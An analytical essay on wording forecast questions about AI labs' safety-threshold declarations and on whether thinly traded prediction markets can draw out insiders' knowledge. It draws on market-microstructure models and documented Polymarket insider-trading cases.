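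Changing "has met the threshold" to "may have met the threshold" in a late draft could also do this without a delay, and it would look like ordinary editing.

Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Two executives approve each report, but the company collects internal criticism first, so other employees have some influence too. Its policy also bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Those rules should also cover bets on what the company will announce, which they don't currently mention.

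### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to settle the question with a fixed test that outsiders run. The autonomy tasks in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, were a good candidate. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. An outside group with access to the model could have run the tasks and settled a question with hardly any argument.

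The drawback is that Anthropic soon decided these abilities didn't require ASL-3 protections. In October 2024 it also stopped relying on prespecified tests, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too conservative. A question built on the 2023 test would have had a clear answer, but the lab no longer considered that test decisive.

A named judge is more flexible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, ran a Manifold market on whether any model released by the end of 2024 would be "dangerously ASL-3". He said in the rules that he would use his own best judgement and give a lot of weight to Anthropic's statements. He could also settle the market at a percentage if there was real uncertainty. A judge can decide even when a lab hedges, but sees only public evidence, and traders end up forecasting the judge's opinions.

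A judge with private access would be better. METR had that access when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Even with this access, METR concluded only that a crossing was "plausible", and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards No. A Yes or No answer would have lost most of that information. It would be better if each judge gave a probability and the question resolved to the average. The Brier score would still work, because forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the average they expect.

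Judges also need time. METR's review covered models as of July 15 and came out 113 days later, on November 5. At that pace, a question about a crossing by December 31 couldn't settle until late April. Forecasters can tolerate a delay, but the audit may never happen. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model over the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold. If it wrongly decides that none is, a review is guaranteed only if the Trust asks, even though an audit would be most useful in that case.

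The easiest remedy is to ask separately whether a model will cross the threshold and whether the lab will declare that it has. Organisers can do this without the lab's permission, and readers can then see when forecasters think a crossing is likely but a declaration is not. Splitting a question spreads money more thinly in a prediction market, but this is less of a problem on a site like Metaculus, where the same nine people can answer three related questions. The question about crossing still needs a judge, and a good judge needs the lab's cooperation.

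### A bad question and a repaired one

Suppose someone had posted this invented question on August 1, 2026:

> Will an OpenAI model reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by August 31, 2026?

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The next day, iClarified published *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), although the article itself reported only that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) and *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) were more accurate headlines.

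On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the framework that defined the threshold.

OpenAI had decided to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity by September 3, the date on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) covered the decision. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel, and had built working exploits for them.

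So the answer is Yes if the judge goes by iClarified's headline, and No if the judge goes by the system card's classification, which came three days after the deadline. If the judge goes by what the model could do, the answer is probably Yes, unless Astra improved a lot in its last few weeks of development.

A repaired version would have three questions, all using a saved copy of OpenAI's definition from August 1:

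- By August 31, will OpenAI state on its own website, without qualification, that a named model meets this definition? "May meet" and "cannot rule out" do not count.
- By August 31, will OpenAI state on its own website that a named model meets this definition, may meet it, or cannot be ruled out as meeting it?
- What average probability will three named outside experts, none of whom may bet on these questions, give on February 28, 2027 that an OpenAI model existing on August 31 met this definition?

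Press reports would not settle any of these questions. Neither would a new framework, because the saved definition would still apply. On August 7, the question about an unqualified declaration would have resolved as No and the question about a hedged one as Yes. The experts' answer would depend on how much OpenAI let them see. If the rules voided the question whenever OpenAI refused access, the company could avoid an embarrassing answer by refusing. The experts should therefore give their probabilities even if OpenAI refuses, using public evidence if that is all they have.

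## Can a thinly traded market bring out what insiders know?

Even with a carefully worded threshold question, a prediction market can draw on inside knowledge only if an insider trades or tips off someone who does. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, said of insiders, "You want them trading" (Fortune, 2026), after the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had barred people from trading contracts tied to their employers.

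The law professor Henry Manne argued in a 1966 book, *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, that insiders' trades push a share price towards what the company is worth. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, applied similar reasoning to questions such as when a project will finish or what a competitor will do next. The people who know the answers often have good reasons to lie or stay vague when asked. In a market, they make money if they are right and lose it if they are wrong, which also discourages people who realise they know less than the average trader from trading.

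An employee at a frontier lab who has seen worrying test results has little to gain from telling an outsider. But if a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if there is a declaration, an employee who thinks a declaration is 90% likely can expect to gain 80 cents per contract.

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* argues that there is more reason to protect informed trading in prediction markets than in stock markets, because prediction markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices. It still argues for excluding contracts that give traders a reason to influence the result, which could rule out many questions about what a lab will announce.

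Hanson accepts that insiders also do harm. Ordinary people lose on average when they trade with someone who knows more, so they become less willing to trade. Economists call this adverse selection.

### How an insider's knowledge gets into the price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how a price can come to reflect an insider's knowledge when nobody knows who the insider is. One insider knows what the asset will be worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the combined order from the insider and the noise traders. They set the price to their best estimate of the asset's value given that order, so they break even on average.

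The insider knows that a bigger order will move the price further and so reduce the profit on each contract. When everyone trades once, the insider's best order *x* and the resulting price *p* are:

*x* = (σᵤ / σᵥ) × (*v* − *p*₀)

*p* = *p*₀ + ½ (σᵥ / σᵤ) × (*x* + *u*)

Here *v* is the true value, *p*₀ is the starting price and *u* is the noise traders' net order. The standard deviation σᵥ measures how uncertain the market makers are about the value, and σᵤ measures how much the noise traders' order varies. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that, on average, the insider moves the price halfway from *p*₀ to *v*. The insider's expected profit is ½σᵥσᵤ.

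Take a contract that pays $1 if a lab makes a declaration and starts at 10 cents. Its payoff has a standard deviation of 30 cents. Let the noise traders' net order have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts. An insider who knows that the answer is Yes buys 3,000 contracts, which raises the price to 55 cents on average, and expects to make $1,350. An insider who knows that the answer is No sells about 333 contracts and expects to make only $17. (Kyle assumed that values follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide for a yes-or-no contract.)

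If noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much and makes twice the profit, and the price is just as accurate. Noise traders provide what Kyle calls "camouflage", and their losses pay for the insider's profits.

In Kyle's model, the price is therefore just as accurate in a very thin market, but only because the insider has nothing to lose by trading. With a hundredth of the noise, an insider who knows the answer is Yes would expect to make $13.50. That is enough for the insider in the model to trade, but probably not for a lab employee who could be sacked for it.

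Kyle also modeled an insider who can trade many times before the answer comes out. The insider splits the order into small pieces, and the price absorbs the information at a steady rate until it reflects all of it by the end of trading. This result assumes a single insider and a known closing date. Insiders would have reason to hurry if the lab could publish at any moment or if they thought a colleague might trade first.

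### Why nobody may take the other side

Without noise traders, the insider may find nobody to trade with. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. It applies to people who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret new evidence, and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. If they then receive private information, they will never agree on a trade because of it, since each can infer from the other's willingness that the deal is a bad one.

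Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. If the answer is Yes, Ben pays Ann $1. If it is No, Ann pays Ben $1. The world can be in one of five states, and both of them know these probabilities:

| State | Probability of this state and Yes | Probability of this state and No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
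| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the state is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks Yes is two-thirds likely. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks No is two-thirds likely. If they reason no further, both accept the bet.

But Ben would always refuse in state 1, because he can identify it and it favours Yes. So if Ann knew only that the state was 1 or 2, she could conclude from Ben's acceptance that it was 2, which favours No, and she would back out. Ben can work out that Ann would refuse in state 2, so if she accepts, the state must be 3, where the bet is a coin toss. Ann reaches the same conclusion by ruling out state 4. If either of them dislikes risk even slightly, there is no bet.

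Outsiders who bet on a lab's next announcement face a similar problem. If a stranger offers to buy a large number of Yes contracts at 20 cents, the offer is a reason to think the contracts are worth more.

Milgrom and Stokey also showed that prices can change to reveal everybody's private information without anyone trading. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on an economics blog, objects that the proof assumes traders can already calculate the new price, which is the hard part. The objection matters for real prediction markets, where somebody has to make an offer before the price can move.

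People do bet on these markets, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. Hanson points out that some people trade for fun or to show off. They can act as Kyle's noise traders. Others disagree about what the evidence means, as the traders in Manifold's ASL-3 market did. Such disagreements can produce plenty of trading even when no one knows anything new about a model.

### What a market maker charges for the risk

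A market maker is a person or program that always quotes a bid, the price at which it buys, and a higher ask, the price at which it sells. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed that adverse selection alone can create a gap between the bid and the ask, even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit.

The ask has to equal the value of the contract given that the next customer wants to buy, and the bid has to equal its value given that the next customer wants to sell. Say everyone starts with a 10% probability of a declaration. Half of the traders know the answer for certain, and the other half buy or sell at random with equal probability. If a declaration is coming, the next trader will buy with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it isn't, the next trader will buy with probability 0.25. By Bayes' rule:

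Ask = (0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25 cents

Bid = (0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 3.6 cents

An uninformed buyer therefore pays 25 cents for something worth 10 cents on the public evidence. The next table repeats the calculation for other proportions of informed traders. "Net purchases" means purchases minus sales.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Bid | Ask | Net purchases that raise the estimate from 10% to at least 90% |
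|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 cents | 10.9 cents | 44 |
| 50% | 3.6 cents | 25 cents | 4 |
| 90% | 0.6 cents | 68 cents | 2 |

When nine in ten traders know the answer, everyone else can infer it from two purchases. But the uninformed tenth would have to pay 68 cents for a 10-cent contract to keep the market going, and it's hard to see why they would.

Glosten and Milgrom showed that the market can shut down when ordinary traders are sensitive to price. Suppose half the traders are informed and the rest will pay no more than 20 cents. The market maker needs 25 cents to break even, so any ask up to 20 cents loses money. At any higher price, only people who know the answer is Yes will buy, so the market maker has to charge the full dollar, which leaves informed traders with nothing to gain from buying.

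A shutdown also sustains itself, because insiders can't reveal what they know through trading while no one is trading. In the model, the market stays closed until the insiders leave or some of their information comes out another way. For a question about a lab's declaration, the market could stay closed until the lab makes the declaration.

The mix of traders could easily be this bad on a question about a lab's internal tests. Few outsiders care whether a company will say that a model meets CBRN-3, so even two or three employees could be a large share of the market. A presidential election, by contrast, attracts millions of people with opinions, and hardly any of them know the result.

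Glosten and Milgrom noted that everyone could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. A sponsor who wants the forecast can pay for the losses instead.

### How a sponsor can pay for information

In a subsidised market, traders as a group can expect to make money, so the no-trade theorem no longer applies. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) describes the market maker's loss as the cost of gathering information. An automated market maker can trade with one person at a time, so a lone insider doesn't have to find somebody who wants the opposite bet.

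*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) builds the best-known design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, from a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who gives probability *r* to the outcome that happens receives a score of *b* ln(*r*), where *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. Anyone can replace the current forecast with their own if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and receive the score for their own. The next forecaster's payment covers each score except the last, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts, however many people trade.

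On a trading site, the same rule appears as an automated market maker that sells contracts. If traders hold *q*₁ Yes contracts and *q*₂ No contracts, the total they have paid depends on a cost function:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of Yes is the rate at which *C* rises as *q*₁ rises:

*p* = e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

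With a larger *b*, a trader has to buy more contracts to move the price by the same amount. To start a market at 10%, the sponsor sets the opening quantities so that the formula gives 0.1. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives a version with a separate parameter for the starting price, and points out that the sponsor's loss is limited even if traders know the answer for certain.

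The sponsor's maximum loss depends on the starting price and occurs when the final price is 100% for the outcome that happens. From a starting price of 50%, it is *b* ln 2, or 0.69*b*. From 10%, it is *b* ln 10, or 2.30*b*, if the answer is Yes, but only 0.11*b* if it is No. If 10% was the right starting probability and traders always end up certain of the answer, the sponsor loses 0.33*b* on average.

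*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment, with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets with the logarithmic rule were more accurate than double auctions, where traders have to match each other's offers. This gives some support for using an automated market maker, but it doesn't show that such a market maker can get a person with a secret to trade.

### The price of attracting one lab employee

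Now consider an insider who believes that a declaration is 90% likely when the price is 10% and *b* is $1,000. To move the price to 90%, the insider buys

1,000 × [ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9)] = 4,394 Yes contracts

and pays 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.1) = $2,197 for them, or 50 cents each on average. If there is a declaration, the contracts pay $4,394 and the insider makes $2,197. If there isn't, the insider loses the $2,197. The expected profit is 0.9 × $4,394 − $2,197, or about $1,758.

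The insider does best by buying until the price reaches 90%. Stopping sooner would leave contracts on sale for less than the insider thinks they are worth, and buying more would mean paying over 90 cents for contracts the insider values at 90.

An expected profit of $1,758 might tempt someone with nothing to lose, but an employee may have equity at risk. If trading carries a 5% chance that the lab finds out and cancels $5 million of that equity, the expected penalty is $250,000. The expected profit is 1.758 times *b*, so *b* would have to exceed about $142,000 for the trade to be worthwhile. The sponsor could then lose up to about $327,000 on this one question.

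Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the employee doesn't mind risk. To move the price to 90%, the employee would have to put up about $312,000 in cash and, by their own estimate, would have a 10% chance of losing it all. Most people would want much better than break-even odds to take that risk.

The subsidy also has to be much larger when the inside information is less surprising. The table keeps the starting price at 10% and the expected penalty at $250,000.

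| Insider's probability of a declaration | Stake if *b* is $1,000 | Expected profit if *b* is $1,000 | *b* that covers the penalty | Sponsor's worst-case loss at that *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2,197 | $1,758 | $142,000 | $327,000 |
| 30% | $251 | $154 | $1.6 million | $3.7 million |
| 1% | $2,303 | $71 | $3.5 million | $8.1 million |

An employee who is almost sure that nothing will happen has to stake slightly more than one who expects a declaration, and stands to make only about 4% as much profit. Insiders therefore have a much stronger reason to trade on an alarming surprise than on reassuring news. A jump to 90% could be very informative, but if the price stays at 10%, insiders may agree with it, may know that the true probability is close to zero, or may not be trading.

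A different pricing formula could shift some of the reward to trades at other prices. Chen and Pennock compared the logarithmic rule with a market maker of their own that had the same maximum loss. Theirs let people trade more near 0% and 100% without moving the price much, but less near 50%. They proved that no formula can beat another at every price for the same maximum loss, so a sponsor has to choose the prices at which to spend more of the money.

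Most of the cost in this example comes from the penalty. If the lab allowed its staff to trade, the same employee might trade for the $1,758, and the sponsor would risk only about $2,300. Whether a lab would allow this, and whether it would be legal, are separate questions.

### What an outsider can read from the price

Even if an insider trades, other people must still recognise the trade as informed. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker knows how likely the next trader is to be an insider, and can therefore work out how much each purchase should change the estimate. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability for a new question about a lab. As the earlier table shows, one purchase should raise a 10% estimate to 10.9% if one trader in twenty is informed, and to 68% if nine in ten are.

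An automated market maker doesn't make that distinction. With *b* at $1,000, spending $405 on Yes contracts moves the price from 10% to 40%. The buyer could be an outsider with a hunch, an insider who thinks the probability is 40%, or an insider who thinks it is 90% but has only $405 to spend.

Somebody may also want the price to be wrong. Suppose the price is 40%, the correct probability, and a lab executive wants the public to see 10%. With *b* at $1,000, the executive can move the price there by spending $1,386 on No contracts. The executive makes a profit of $405 if there is no declaration and loses the $1,386 if there is one. The expected loss is $311, which a company might consider a small amount to pay for the publicity.

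An informed trader would expect to make the same $311 by moving the price back to 40%. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) analyses this effect by adding a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. Other traders know that the manipulator exists but aren't sure what price the manipulator wants. They allow for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the manipulation works like noise trading and makes informed trading more profitable. More people therefore become informed, and prices can become more accurate on average.

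The result is a good answer to the claim that manipulation always ruins a market. It is less reassuring for questions about AI labs, because it assumes people can get informed if the rewards are high enough. Outsiders can study polling data before an election, but they can't study an unpublished red-teaming report. If employees are afraid to trade, there may be no trader who knows enough to correct the executive's price. A bigger subsidy helps a little by making manipulation more expensive. With *b* at $142,000, the same push would cost about $44,000 on average.

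Labelling the insiders would make the price easier to interpret. Hanson suggested requiring better-informed traders to announce their trades, perhaps an hour before trading with less-informed ones. Ordinary traders could then avoid trading with them. But in Kyle's model, all of the insider's profit comes from being hard to tell apart from other traders. If an insider announced a purchase, others could buy first and push up the price the insider pays. A sponsor who wanted insiders to trade under a label would probably have to pay them in some other way.

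### Long-dated questions tie up money

Traders pay for contracts upfront and may wait years for the answer. Glosten and Milgrom left this out because their model covers the short period after insiders learn something, but it matters a lot for a question such as whether a lab will make a declaration by the end of 2030.

If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid in four years is worth 82 cents today. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of a declaration in those four years will pay at most 0.8 cents for a Yes contract and 81 cents for a No contract. If Yes costs 18 cents and No costs 82 cents, this person won't buy either. So the price of Yes could stay at 18 cents even if every trader thought the probability was 1%.

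Platforms usually pay out on a "by 2030" question as soon as the event happens. An employee who learns that a declaration is coming next month can therefore buy Yes and collect within weeks, while one who learns that the lab has dropped its plans has to wait until 2030 to collect on No. This adds to the imbalance in the last table, where trading on good news already paid much less than trading on bad news.

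A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds. It can also let traders use one bet as security for another, which *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) treats as one of the basic design issues. In a real-money version of Manifold's inconsistent ASL-4 market, for example, a trader could buy No on the earlier date for 50 cents and Yes on the later date for 48 cents. At least one of the two contracts must pay, so the trader would get back at least a dollar for 98 cents. A guaranteed 2% is a poor return if the money is stuck for over a year. But because the pair always pays at least a dollar, the platform could safely lend the trader most of the cost, and correcting the prices would then be worth the effort.

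### Are a few informed trades enough?

Hanson answers complaints about thin markets by arguing that a prediction market needs only enough volume to "induce a few people who have relevant information to trade". The arithmetic above supports this. One insider with $2,197 can move a subsidised price from 10% to 90%, and if half of the traders in Glosten and Milgrom's market know the answer, four net purchases move the price as far.

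Data from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, also suggest that price accuracy depends mostly on a minority of traders. In a working paper covered by The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied about $13.8 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that suspected insiders moved prices faster than other traders but were active only around isolated events.

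The team also looked at company earnings, which insiders know before the public does. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers writes that prediction markets picked the right outcome 78% of the time on the day before an announcement, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Unlike earnings, though, a lab's first declaration of a new kind has no set schedule and no past results for traders to learn from.

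*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.2 billion trades, has more direct evidence on thin markets. Markets with a wide gap between the bid and the ask had smaller forecasting errors than those with a narrow gap. The paper attributes this to obscure questions attracting specialists rather than people who trade on a whim. That fits Hanson's reply, but the errors may also be smaller because many obscure questions have nearly certain answers, which produce low Brier scores. The same paper found larger errors in markets with more of the one-sided trading that economists often take as a sign of insiders. That finding doesn't fit easily with a simple account in which informed trades make prices more accurate.

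Three percent of 1.72 million accounts is more than 50,000, but a market with 20 randomly chosen accounts would have only about an even chance of including any of them. Manifold's two ASL-4 markets had nine and five traders. The real odds may be better, because skilled traders seek out mispriced questions, but on Polymarket they could usually make money from public information that others had missed or been slow to use. For an unpublished test result at Anthropic or OpenAI, the "few people" in Hanson's reply have to be lab insiders or the small number of outsiders the lab has let in, who have the most to lose by trading.

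## What happened when insiders traded on AI companies' plans?

In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff about the firing earlier in the year. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces Wired's report, calls it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

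OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know what the employee knew, how much they bet or whether the trades moved a price.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

The other evidence about OpenAI is circumstantial. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under wallet addresses instead of names, so anyone can search them for odd patterns. The financial data platform Unusual Whales searched OpenAI-themed events going back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the significance of the investment. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

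The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. Thirteen wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Few newcomers start with that much. But the total includes only wallets that bet correctly, and it would be much weaker evidence of insider trading if a similar number of new wallets had bet the other way. One person could also have opened all 13 wallets.

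The Altman bet is weaker evidence. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again. By then the press was reporting talks about bringing him back, so a newspaper reader could have made the same bet.

In December 2025, The Information found another group, a handful of accounts that had bet OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, or about $3,000 each. Someone without inside information might have made the same bet after noticing how often OpenAI releases models.

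Unusual Whales' criteria fit an insider who opens an account, makes one big bet and leaves, but they also fit an ordinary person who signs up because of a single news story. Even a good screen will flag many such people, because they greatly outnumber insiders. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet on OpenAI events and 50 belong to insiders. If a screen catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 40 insiders and about 100 innocent traders. These numbers are invented, as nobody has published the real error rates for Unusual Whales' screen.

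### The Google employee

US prosecutors have much more detailed evidence against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. Polymarket let people bet on who would top Google's annual Year in Search list. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool, then traded under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

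According to Fortune (2026), the complaint says he bet hundreds of thousands of dollars against famous candidates such as Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump, even when Polymarket prices gave them a high chance. He also backed the musician d4vd when the price was close to zero. NICE Actimize's *Prediction Markets, Inside Information and the CFTC* puts the payout at roughly $3.9 million in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency. If he held his contracts until they settled, he paid about 70 cents for each dollar he collected. Much of his money probably went on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, and the d4vd bet gave the market most of the new information.

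Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Google put the engineer on leave and called the betting "a serious breach of our policies". Google also said that the tool he used was available to all its employees.

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. On September 2, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), again drawing on Wired, reports that he doesn't outright deny profiting from internal information. His lawyers argue that US commodities law doesn't cover these bets, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Press coverage up to early December mentions no ruling.

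### Could an observer have read the signal?

The sums won by betting on OpenAI's launches don't show how the prices moved. The Google case gives some idea of this, as do two military cases from outside AI.

One case is the prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid he had helped plan. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that he allegedly opened his account on December 26, 2025, eight days before the raid, and spent $33,934. He has pleaded not guilty. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes the other case, the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. Six new wallets made about $1.2 million on the strike, and nobody has publicly shown who owned them.

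| Event | Price when the suspect bought | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| d4vd tops Google's list | Near zero | Seven weeks at most |
| Capture of Maduro | About 8 cents on average | Eight days at most |
| US strike on Iran | 17 cents at one account's first trade | 71 minutes |

(The Maduro price is an estimate from the $33,934 stake and a payout of a little over $400,000.)

Someone who looked only at these prices would have thought each event unlikely. The suspects' purchases may have raised the prices afterwards, but Van Dyke's can't have raised them much while he was buying, or his average price would have been higher. A price of 17% could still have been useful to someone who knew it had been 5% the day before.

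These movements are hard to measure properly. *ForesightFlow*, a 2026 project, proposed an "Information Leakage Score" for informed trading on prediction markets. A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), tried to apply a version of it to eighteen markets on the Iran conflict, but only one market had all the data the method needed.

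An observer can learn more from watching the accounts than from watching the price. According to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026), blockchain engineer Haeju Jeong was the first to notice AlphaRaccoon's trades in the public records. Some traders act on such patterns immediately. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that after one suspicious account bet on US action in Iran hours before the bombing, two others copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

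Copying a real insider's bets can still lose money. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, Spagnuolo allegedly first bet that Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, and switched to d4vd only when Google's internal data changed. Anyone who copied the first bet and then stopped watching would have lost. A lab employee who trades on preliminary test results could mislead people in the same way, since later tests or a management decision can overturn what those results suggested.

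Observers can also misread the direction of a trade. Earlier research found that Polymarket's public trade feed often mislabels buys as sells and vice versa, so *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) took its data directly from the blockchain.

### How common is informed trading?

Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026, covering over 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market on five signals:

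- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader made it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and Mitts and Ofir estimate their unusual profits at $143 million. They consider this a lower bound because they excluded positions under $500 and looked only at purchases.

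Luck can't explain that result for the whole group, but skill might explain part of it. The screen counts profit as a sign of inside knowledge, so it is more likely to flag winners. The flags also average more than four markets for every wallet in the data, and it is hard to believe that the average Polymarket wallet had secret information about four events. Mitts and Ofir say that they can't rule out coincidence or trades that hedged other positions.

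A known case gives some idea of how well the ranking works. Israeli authorities charged a person over bets on the country's June 2025 strike on Iran, and the gains of one Polymarket account closely matched those alleged. According to a news report reposted by newscontroller (2026), that account's most suspicious trade ranked 3,662nd. This is a good result, in the top 2% of flagged trades, but an investigator starting from the top would have had to look at 3,661 other trades first.

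Other studies give much smaller numbers. Gómez-Cram and colleagues credited about 3% of accounts with most of the movement towards correct prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that the same study identified only 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, that may have traded on non-public information.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, looked for "long shots", meaning bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time. If the prices had been right, they should have won at most 35% of the time. The group later picked out 152 wallets that had bet on military markets and won 97.2% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than the first because the accounts typically made a lucrative bet, cashed out and disappeared, a pattern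 that losing accounts could not follow.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* also reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. Forecast questions about a lab's declarations usually take that form too. An insider can often profit from such a contract by knowing only the schedule, so a bet on a declaration might show only that the lab was about to publish, and nothing else about the model.

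Kalshi has produced less public evidence. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that figure in the first quarter of 2026. But an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and the increase could come from more insider trading, more customers or more effort by Kalshi.

### The law in December 2026

Mitts and Ofir explain that the two main US legal theories of insider trading apply only to securities, and that most event contracts probably aren't securities. Prosecutors have instead used commodities and wire fraud laws.

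The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US commodities regulator, said in a February 2026 advisory that it can pursue insider trading on prediction markets under Rule 180.1, its main anti-fraud rule. It has filed civil cases against Van Dyke and Spagnuolo. Its power depends on whether an event contract is a "swap", a type of derivative. The law defines swaps to include contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

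Courts haven't settled how much that covers. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of a platform called Novig were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin denied the CFTC an injunction in its dispute with the state over event contracts because the agency hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

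Judge Margaret Garnett left the same question for Van Dyke's trial, which began with jury selection on December 7. The answer could decide three of the five charges. When the defence argued in October that Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect, Garnett asked about Venezuela's oil wealth, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026).

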